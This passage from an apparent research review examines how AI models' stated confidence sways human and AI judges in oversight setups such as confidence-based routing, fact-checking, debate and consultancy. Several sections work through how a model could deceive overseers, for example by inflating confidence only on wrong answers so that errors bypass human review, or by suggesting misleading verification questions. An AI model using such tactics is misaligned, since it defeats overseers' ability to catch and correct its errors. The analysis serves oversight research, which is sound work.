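| Confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Participants had been told that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically, so a general warning was not enough.

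Feedback helped, but unsure participants still sided with the always-wrong model 61% of the time. About 40% would have changed their answers by chance, given how unsure they were. The model's success stayed reliably above chance unless people were both confident and aware of the four errors.

A judge's own confidence is a risky safeguard, however, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

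The 67% in the third row points to a danger in feedback. After these participants had seen the model answer four questions correctly, it persuaded two thirds of them to abandon their own correct answer to the fifth. Without feedback, an equally accurate model did this only 38% of the time. A good record on questions the judge can check therefore gives a model more influence when it argues for something false.

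People often sensed that something was wrong but didn't act on it later. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that the model defended against them, but only 48% of the false ones. This resistance didn't carry over to the fifth question. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. Those who over-relied most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted the false information.

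Even when people saw that a model was wrong, they learned little about why. In the first experiment, participants thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong model was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that it had instructions to mislead them (5.9). An overseer could likewise learn to distrust a model without learning whether its miscalibration was trained in or strategic.

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, and every participant saw the right answers. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

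A human adviser's record mattered little here, although it mattered a lot to participants in Sah and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Sah and colleagues' advisers gave only numbers, while these advisers had to explain themselves. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model, and a bad explanation could cancel the benefit of having been right.

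Jones and colleagues tested the effect of an adviser's track record, but didn't vary how confident the adviser sounded. Still, if people can't learn from a model's wrong answers without feedback, it is fairly safe to infer that they also can't learn that its confidence in those answers was inflated. The participants had only a few short conversations and no financial reason to be accurate, so professional overseers with more time might do better.

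### When overstated confidence helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can make the people it advises more accurate. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's position on the same slider, and could then move their own. The advice was actually the average of earlier participants' responses, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. It was more accurate than participants were on their own, but they left their answers unchanged about half the time.

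Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to find how much to exaggerate an AI's confidence to make people's final answers most accurate. The exaggeration never changed which answer the AI recommended. When they tested it on new participants, accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. Among 100 people in the UK who judged paintings or city photographs, those who saw the exaggerated confidence gave final answers that were 5.2 points more accurate than those of people who saw the original.

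This worked because people had been underusing good advice. On the paintings, people were right 64% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements, so almost any push towards it would help. On the sarcasm and income questions, the advice was only a little better than the people, so it would be right in about 60% of disagreements, and the gains were smaller.

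The same reasoning may explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite. Their AI was right 70% of the time and their participants 65%, so participants had little to gain from following it more often. Dhuliawala and colleagues reconcile the findings in another way, noting that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people react to miscalibration over time. The participants in that study received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not notice the exaggeration and start to distrust the advice.

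The benefit is unlikely to carry over to an adviser whose interests differ from the judge's. An assigned consultant is right only half the time. If the judge alone is right 64% of the time, and we again assume independent errors, the consultant would be right in only 36% of their disagreements. Each additional time the judge accepted the consultant's answer over their own would then lower the judge's accuracy on average.

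Even a model that is usually right can mislead a judge by exaggerating its confidence selectively. Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated the AI's confidence without changing how its answers ranked by confidence, so the most confident answers were still the most likely to be right. A model that gains from being believed has no incentive to preserve that ranking. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 questions and inflates its confidence only on the ten it gets wrong. Then every extra answer the judge accepts because of the inflation will be wrong.

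This is an argument, not an experimental result, because Vodrahalli and colleagues tested only exaggeration they had designed to help the judge. They acknowledge that exaggeration can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. The conflict of interest is common, and Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

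### Where the truth stays hidden

An overseer can get some feedback by mixing in questions with known answers. Enough of these would expose a model like Model C, which overstates its confidence everywhere, but not a model that is well calibrated on questions people can check and overconfident on the rest. Jones and colleagues' third experiment suggests that the second model's good record on the checkable questions would make people more willing to accept its false answers.

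On questions without known answers, feedback may come late or never. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that over-reliance is harder to detect in personal and ethical advice, for example, because there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. The bank officer's question does have a correct answer, in clause 31, but the officer may learn it only if someone disputes the warehouse sale, perhaps years later. Until then, the officer knows of no error that would cast doubt on the consultant's "95% sure", and may approve many more sales because of similar statements.

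## What have oversight experiments with human judges found?

Oversight experiments ask people to judge answers they cannot fully check, and measure how often they reach the right verdict. Most compare whole methods, such as debate and consultancy, and few isolate the effect of a model's confidence. That confidence can affect oversight before anyone reads it, because some systems use it to decide which answers people check.

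### Letting confidence decide what people check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system for fact-checking. Trained fact-checkers determined whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users was accurate. An AI fact-checker then searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts matched those of the trained checkers on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers' verdicts matched on 75.1%, or 80.6% by majority vote among several workers.

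The AI's verdicts were better overall than the workers' majority vote, but not on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. This confidence measured the agreement among the AI's sampled verdicts and could range from 50% to 100%. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority vote otherwise.

This rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people, who got 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured it on.

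If inflated confidence lifted all 280 sentences above the threshold, people would never see them, the 30 correct verdicts would be lost, and accuracy would fall back to 87.7%. The rule acts on the confidence figures automatically, so this would happen even if nobody believed them. The loss grows as the human checkers improve. In a later round, people who could see evidence that the AI had gathered brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, so almost 70 correct verdicts, or 3.6 percentage points, would have been lost to the same inflation.

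A model that inflated its confidence only where it was wrong would do more damage. The AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences. Individual workers judging without help were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, and wrong on 28.7% of those it got right. At these rates, workers correct 68 errors and introduce 49 under honest routing, a net gain of 19. If inflated confidence keeps the 111 errors from reaching them, they correct nothing and still introduce 49. Overall accuracy then drops to about 85%, which is worse than with no human check.

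The AI could not have done this by changing its wording, because Jain and colleagues computed its confidence from 50 samples. Changing the wording could work against a routing rule that relies on stated confidence.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used stated confidence to route questions. They asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, averaged the confidence it reported for its most common answer, and recalibrated that average to match the model's accuracy on other questions. The 952 test questions covered tasks ranging from reading long stories to spotting deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, too small to distinguish from chance.

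On 8.9% of all the questions, the AI was wrong and people were right, so a perfect routing rule could have gained 8.9 points. The AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify these questions. On the deception tasks, its AUC was about 0.5, the same as guessing, and computed confidence did no better. As with Model C, recalibration could not fix this. Inflating the confidence figures would do little harm on such tasks, but only because the honest figures were already of little use.

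### Showing people the verdict, the evidence or the confidence

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people when they receive a low-confidence sentence. They divided workers into ten groups of about 72; one worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table covers the same 280 sentences and includes the most relevant displays. Its last column compares each group's odds of a correct verdict with the unaided group's.

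| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Odds of a correct verdict when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | Baseline (61.5% correct) |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | No significant change (64.0% correct) |
| Verdict alone | Significantly higher than with no help | 16% to 29% lower, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher than with no help | 30% lower |
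| Full trace: evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 54% lower |
| Full trace and confidence | 84% | 47% lower |
| Two traces arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The entry for the verdict alone is a range because Jain and colleagues report one range for several displays.

A verdict shown with a confidence score caused statistically significant over-reliance (p = 0.042), and a verdict alone did not. This is weak evidence that the confidence score did the harm. The two effects may be almost the same size, at 30% and up to 29%, and Jain and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. Adding a confidence score to the full trace also led to slightly less over-reliance than the trace alone. The full trace did far more harm than the bare verdict, with or without a score.

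The scores were also low and fairly accurate. Every sentence in this comparison had a confidence of 62% or less, and the AI was right on 60.5% of them. People saw labels such as "low (60%)", meaning that the verdict was only a little more reliable than a coin toss. The study tests the effect of displaying low, fairly accurate confidence scores, so it can't show how people would have responded to "high (95%)" on the same sentences.

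In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a wider range of scores as they checked facts. Participants used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was lower. But the high and low scores belonged to different claims, so differences between the claims may explain part of the gap.

In the work of Jain and colleagues, evidence alone was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It did significantly better than the verdict with confidence and the two opposing traces, but not significantly better than the remaining displays. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast: a language model's explanations led people to miss errors, while retrieved passages made them rely on the AI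 less. A probable reason is that an AI can reach the wrong verdict from good evidence, and a person who sees only the evidence can still reach the right one.

People over-relied on the full trace even though the interface warned them several times that the AI's output could be misleading. A bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this either. When the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who was at least 80% accurate, people without help correctly judged 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4%. But among people who could earn the bonus, those who saw the full trace without the AI's confidence still had odds of a correct verdict on these sentences about two thirds lower than those without help.

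The results changed with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full trace with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so this fits the earlier finding that people gain from following advice only when it is better than their own judgment. The full trace without confidence did not significantly lower accuracy, but again there is no direct test of what the confidence score added.

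Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant, so there is no clear sign that the display helped them reject wrong answers. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it isn't in the sense used here, because people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help.

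### Checking the answer independently

An overseer who distrusts a model's account can look for outside evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers do this for 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

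Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they saw it, and more confident again after their research. Their confidence rose even on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, though by less. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, depending on the group. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer without checking, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve on that approach.

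Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

Judges who research an answer and find no contradiction should become a little more confident in it. Suppose research exposes a wrong answer 40% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who starts at 75% and finds no contradiction should go up to 83%. But across all the wrong answers, the judge's average confidence should fall to 50%, because it drops to zero in the 40% of cases where research exposes the error. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They may have overestimated how likely their research was to expose an error. Or online sources may have been misleading on the same points that misled GPT-4, which is hard to rule out with only 12 wrong answers.

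The bank officer could make the same mistake by searching the loan agreement for "warehouse" and "sale". If clause 31 mentions only "collateral", the search finds nothing against clause 14, and the officer becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. These gave no overall benefit, and were associated with worse results in the first of two waves of participants. Experts reviewed the questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The experiment gave GPT-4 no reason to mislead people, but a model that gained from being believed could presumably suggest questions that steer people away from its errors.

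The participants knew GPT-4's general record but saw no confidence for individual answers. This was like attaching the same honest confidence statement to every answer, as Model A does. The experiment shows how people can continue to trust a generally reliable model after searching for errors. If the model stated higher confidence in an answer, people would start out trusting it more, and their research might be no better at correcting that trust, but Recchia and colleagues didn't test this.

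Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging result in scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people who could talk to an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The re-analysis covered 399 of those attempts, all on exam-style questions from the MMLU test. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent no messages.

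This pattern suggests a simple strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions. If they guess on the other 70, they will get about 47 right in total. A model that is right 65% of the time on both the 30 and the 70 will get 65 right. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the 70, the pair will get about 75 right without anyone detecting an error. The advantage disappears once the model also knows those 30 answers, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

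The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may send more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same correlation. The correlation did not appear on a second test, about long stories that people had no time to read in full. That fits the explanation, because people could not have known those answers in advance.

Recchia and colleagues ran a smaller experiment and found no advantage from talking to the model. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75% of the questions, while people who could chat with it were right on 69%. Other participants, who also saw the model's arguments for both options before chatting, were right on 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

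### Does an opponent help?

In debate, a second model searches for errors. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with assigned consultancy on claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

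Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who reached 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was under five points and not statistically significant.

Consultancy didn't help because the consultant gained about as much support for wrong answers as for right ones. In the session counts, the share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose from 62% to 84% when it argued for the right answer, and from 39% to 63% when it argued for the wrong one. Among judges who began with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept their answer.

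Consultancy also worsened the judges' sense of how much they knew. Those with mainstream views who stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident on a 100-point scale after consultancy, compared with 10 after debate. If the judges' confidence ratings are treated as probabilities, their Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate.

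Rahman and colleagues had two AI models identify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was pointing to conflicting evidence, and emotional appeals were rare. They do not report how often expressions of certainty appeared, so it is unclear whether confident wording contributed to the consultant's success. They also ran the sessions with GPT-4o as the judge. It was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as the human judges. When they gave both the judge and the debaters the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, the judge's accuracy rose to 78.5%.

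Carro, Mester and colleagues report a larger study in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 human judges considered claims about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate (p = 0.028), but did not change significantly among those who questioned a single consultant (51.25% to 48.75%).

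The first result is less decisive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 judges answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Because this group started below the 50% expected from guessing, some improvement was likely even if the debate taught them nothing. Their final accuracy is not reliably above 50%, and a simple comparison with the consultancy group's final accuracy would not be statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues' findings are stronger evidence for debate because their two groups started at almost the same accuracy.

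Carro and colleagues also found that more confident judges were right more often. Of the people who had read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those among them who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined judges into groups and gave more weight to the more confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

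However, weighting judges' votes by their confidence could make a model's confidence statements more valuable to exploit. If sounding certain makes judges both more likely to agree with the model and more confident in agreeing, the model gains more votes and each vote counts for more. This is an inference, because Carro and colleagues didn't vary how confident the debaters sounded.

They also gave the debates to AI judges, which knew much more about the topics than people did.

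| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Consultancy significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84% to 77%. Debate reduced the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, to the level of guessing. Gemma's initial answers were mostly right, but debate led it to abandon many of them. The AI judges had less room to improve than people did, but that can't explain Gemma's decline.

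Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about a topic, then had them discuss each debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right view gave it up 29.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong view. The lone correct judges switched more often even though they were slightly more confident on average, but the difference in switching was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for confidence. In panels of seven, where up to three judges could be in the minority, mixing different models reversed the pattern, with minority judges giving up the wrong view 27.8% of the time and the right view 11.1% of the time.

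Both of these human studies compare debate with a consultant who is right only half the time. This is a weak baseline, because the models people oversee in practice are usually right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Debate may therefore protect people from an adviser assigned to mislead them, yet do no better than accepting a good model's answers.

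### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published debate or consultancy experiment with human judges that varies only the model's stated confidence. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't show whether having an opponent weakens the influence of confident wording. The influence might cancel out when both debaters sound equally certain, but when one sounds more certain, the judge might side with that debater.

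The closest experiment varied features of one side's arguments other than stated confidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who was guilty in four short detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: adding jargon, adding logical fallacies, adding length, or changing which information came early. They left the facts of the story and the other side's arguments unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

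The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Presentation therefore affected verdicts even though the opponent could reply. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had the altered style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that recognising a tactic may help people resist it.

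The result applies only partly to stated confidence. Some of the changes altered the argument as well as its style, because the longer versions added a reason and the fallacies added bad reasoning. Adding jargon came closest to changing only the wording. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, but none of the four changes had a significant effect on its own. The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, so the average effect of such rewriting is probably smaller.

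The same design would work for confidence. Researchers could take a finished debate and replace "I think" with "I am certain" in one side's turns, leaving every quotation and argument unchanged. Liu and colleagues had about 80 judges for each style, but their margins of error imply that detecting an 8.6-point shift from a single style would take around 300. The stronger wording would have to appear equally often on the right and wrong sides. Otherwise, judges who followed the more confident debater would seem to have become better or worse at finding the truth.

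## Are AI judges moved by stated certainty?

To test whether stated certainty moves an AI judge, a researcher can have a language model judge each answer twice, first as written and then with an epistemic marker added, and count how many verdicts change. A judge that attends only to the content should give the same verdict both times. This experiment is easy to run on AI judges, but nobody seems to have run it on debate with human judges.

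### Changing only the marker

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER. It uses the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that chat models produced most often. GPT-4o inserted them into answers, and people checked that the results read naturally.

One part of EMBER covers 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer it has to mark as correct or incorrect. The table shows the verdict switch rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when a marker is added to the answer. The table covers answers that GPT-4 wrote, 844 of them right and 156 wrong.

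| Judge | Right answer, strengthened | Right answer, weakened | Wrong answer, strengthened | Wrong answer, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.2% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 19.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% |

Hedges usually changed more verdicts than expressions of certainty did. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers when they were worded plainly but only 73.7% of the same answers with a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer.

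A switch rate can overstate the effect of a marker, because a judge may also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) correct for this by subtracting the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated. EMBER doesn't make this correction, but chance should produce about as many switches in each direction. When GPT-4o judged hedged right answers, it newly rejected 19.4% of them and newly accepted 0.4%, so chance can't explain much of that effect. Its switches on strengthened answers were fewer and more mixed in direction, and some could be noise.

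Four of the five AI judges accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers included a strengthener, a phrase that expresses certainty. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers in plain wording and 38% with a strengthener. The exception was GPT-4-turbo, which accepted 0.3 percentage points more.

Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, with three people assigned to each type of wording. They were right 87.3% of the time with plain or strengthened wording and 87.0% with hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* concludes that human judges don't share the bias. But these people also had the reference answer so, unlike the players in the trivia games, they didn't need to rely on the wording.

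### When plain wording beats certainty

The other part of EMBER is closer to debate. The judge sees an instruction and two responses, one right and one wrong, without a reference answer. The researchers tested all nine combinations of wording on 823 items and showed each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong response.

| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
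|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 23.0% | 11.5% | 22.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain | Strengthened | 15.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Strengthened | Plain | 32.6% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Strengthened | Strengthened | 21.4% | 13.2% | 20.8% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Weakened | Strengthened | 47.8% | 24.2% | 36.6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Weakened | Plain | 53.2% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 13.7% | 11.7% |

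All five judges chose the wrong response less often when it had a strengthener and the correct one was plain. The warehouse debate matches the fifth row, with "I am certain" on the wrong side and "probably" on the correct one. Every judge made more errors in that row than when both sides used plain wording. But the last row shows that the dishonest debater would do even better by dropping "I am certain" and asserting that clause 14 permits the sale.

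The judges may still have responded to confidence, since plain assertions convey it too. Rathi and colleagues found the same preference in people. The judges may also have been reacting to clumsy phrasing. One of the benchmark's strengthened responses reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which few people would write.

When both responses had a strengthener, the error rate stayed within two points of the rate for plain wording, so equal certainty on both sides roughly cancelled out on average. But when both responses had hedges, Llama-3-8B still changed 22.1% of its individual verdicts, although its overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points.

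Hedging lowered the judge's preference for a response far more when neither response was guaranteed to be right or wrong. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. This 36-point drop is about twice the same judge's drop on items with one clearly right response. Wording may matter more when the content doesn't clearly favor one response, though the two tests also used different responses.

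Newer models have replaced all of these judges, and the larger judges tested were generally more robust, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current judges.

### What newer judges do

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of EMBER's full design on current judges. The nearest test is in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The wrong answers used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the right answers used phrases such as "It is possible that".

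Claude Opus 4.6 chose the confident wrong answer on 1.0% of the questions, Gemma 4 26B on 7.2% and gpt-oss-120b on 7.6%. Yin and colleagues report no results for the same answers in plain wording, so we can't tell how many of these errors the confident wording caused. It lowered each judge's accuracy by at most that judge's error rate. When the prompt warned the judges about assertive phrasing, the errors of the two weaker models fell by about half, which suggests that the wording had caused some of them.

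Fake evidence misled the judges much more than confident wording did. In another version of the test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, while the right answer was stated plainly. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer 21.2% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 28.8% and Gemma 49.0%. The right answers weren't hedged in this version, so the wrong answers had less of an advantage in tone. An invented citation seems to work as a stronger confidence statement than "definitively" because it implies that someone else has checked the answer.

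These judges probably knew many of the answers already, because TruthfulQA has been public since 2021. The results show that capable judges can disregard assertive wording on familiar questions, but the judges might do worse on questions they couldn't answer alone, which is the case that matters for oversight.

Lukassen and colleagues provide some indirect support for that concern. They tested seven LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The tests used irrelevant cues other than stated certainty, such as fake citations and claims that most people prefer one answer. For the decision models, most of these cues mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure of. Good calibration did not protect a model from the cues.

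Having a judge compare identical texts is a cleaner way to rule out differences in content. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that adding confident phrasing or extra length could sway an AI judge even between identical summaries. The judge's written explanation changed with its verdict. An overseer who read the explanation to check the verdict could therefore find a plausible reason for a choice that the wording had caused.

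AI judges may be swayed more by reasons than by a forceful tone. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle both images and text. Adding a plain explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which judges rejected it by 12.7 points on average. An explanation written to persuade did no better, lowering the rate by 12.5 points. The open models were the most affected, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

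A judge's own certainty was not much of a safeguard either. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once they saw a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty and gave no support for the answer.

### Two studies of other kinds of confidence

Some research on AI debate uses "confidence" to mean something other than what a debater says. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model calmly explain a right answer while a second defended a wrong one forcefully, with emotion and no sign of doubt. A third copy judged which was right. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

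Their main measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, weights each verdict by the judge's own confidence. To calculate this confidence, the researchers rescale the judge's 1-to-5 certainty rating to a maximum of 1 and multiply it by a measure taken from the judge's token probabilities. They then divide the total confidence of the wrong verdicts by the total confidence of all verdicts. If a judge picks the wrong side in three debates out of ten, with confidence of 0.9 in those three and 0.5 in the other seven, the weighted rate is 2.7 / 6.2, or 44%, instead of 30%. The measure reflects how confident a judge is in its wrong verdicts, which would matter to anyone who trusts the judge's more confident verdicts.

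The experiment can't show that the debater's certainty caused those errors, because the wrong side was always forceful and the right side always calm. In one example, the wrong side answers "Absolutely not" when asked whether sharks can get cancer, then claims that they have a unique immune system. A judge could be persuaded by the certainty or by the false reason, or it might not know the answer. The emotional tone may also have worked against the wrong side. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%.

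*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied computed confidence in debates about how to score student essays. A Constructor argued for a range of scores, and an Auditor challenged the argument. GPT-4o-mini played both roles, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each token it wrote. GPT-5-mini then rated the quality of the reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence.

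Token probabilities separated responses with critical failures from the rest fairly well for the Constructor (AUC 0.804) and less well for the Auditor (0.634). Their average correlation with quality ratings was also about twice as high for the Constructor (0.335 against 0.177). If this holds more widely, an overseer could use confidence computed from token probabilities to screen a model's case for its own answer, but this would work less well for a critic's objections.

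The figures are probably optimistic, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each comparison. The figures come from essay scoring alone and measure agreement with another AI's ratings rather than with the truth. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not instruct any debaters to lie. They also did not test whether confident wording changes a verdict.

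### How often judges follow the wrong side

In their 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy, Kenton and colleagues asked a more basic question, which was how often a judge sides with a model that was free to choose its answer and chose the wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All of these models have since been superseded.

In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the consultant had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one. On questions without a source article or images, the consultant picked the right answer 84% of the time. If a judge approves 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, 16% of the approved answers will be wrong, the same share as with no judge.

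Open debate made the judges less willing to follow the first debater's choice. They were much more accurate when that choice was wrong and somewhat less accurate when it was right. The net effect on accuracy varied with the task and the judge. When training a model, though, avoiding rewards for errors can be worth losing some correct approvals.

The judges also did worse when the consultant chose the wrong answer itself than when the researchers assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model picks wrong answers mostly on hard questions, where the judge struggles too. Experiments that assign wrong answers at random may therefore make a judge look better at catching a model's errors than it would be in practice.

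These results measure how far the judges deferred but don't explain why. The consultants' tone, their arguments and the judges' ignorance could all have contributed. Asking the judges to reason step by step before ruling didn't improve their accuracy and tended to lower it, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent deference.

### Testimony or a claim to check

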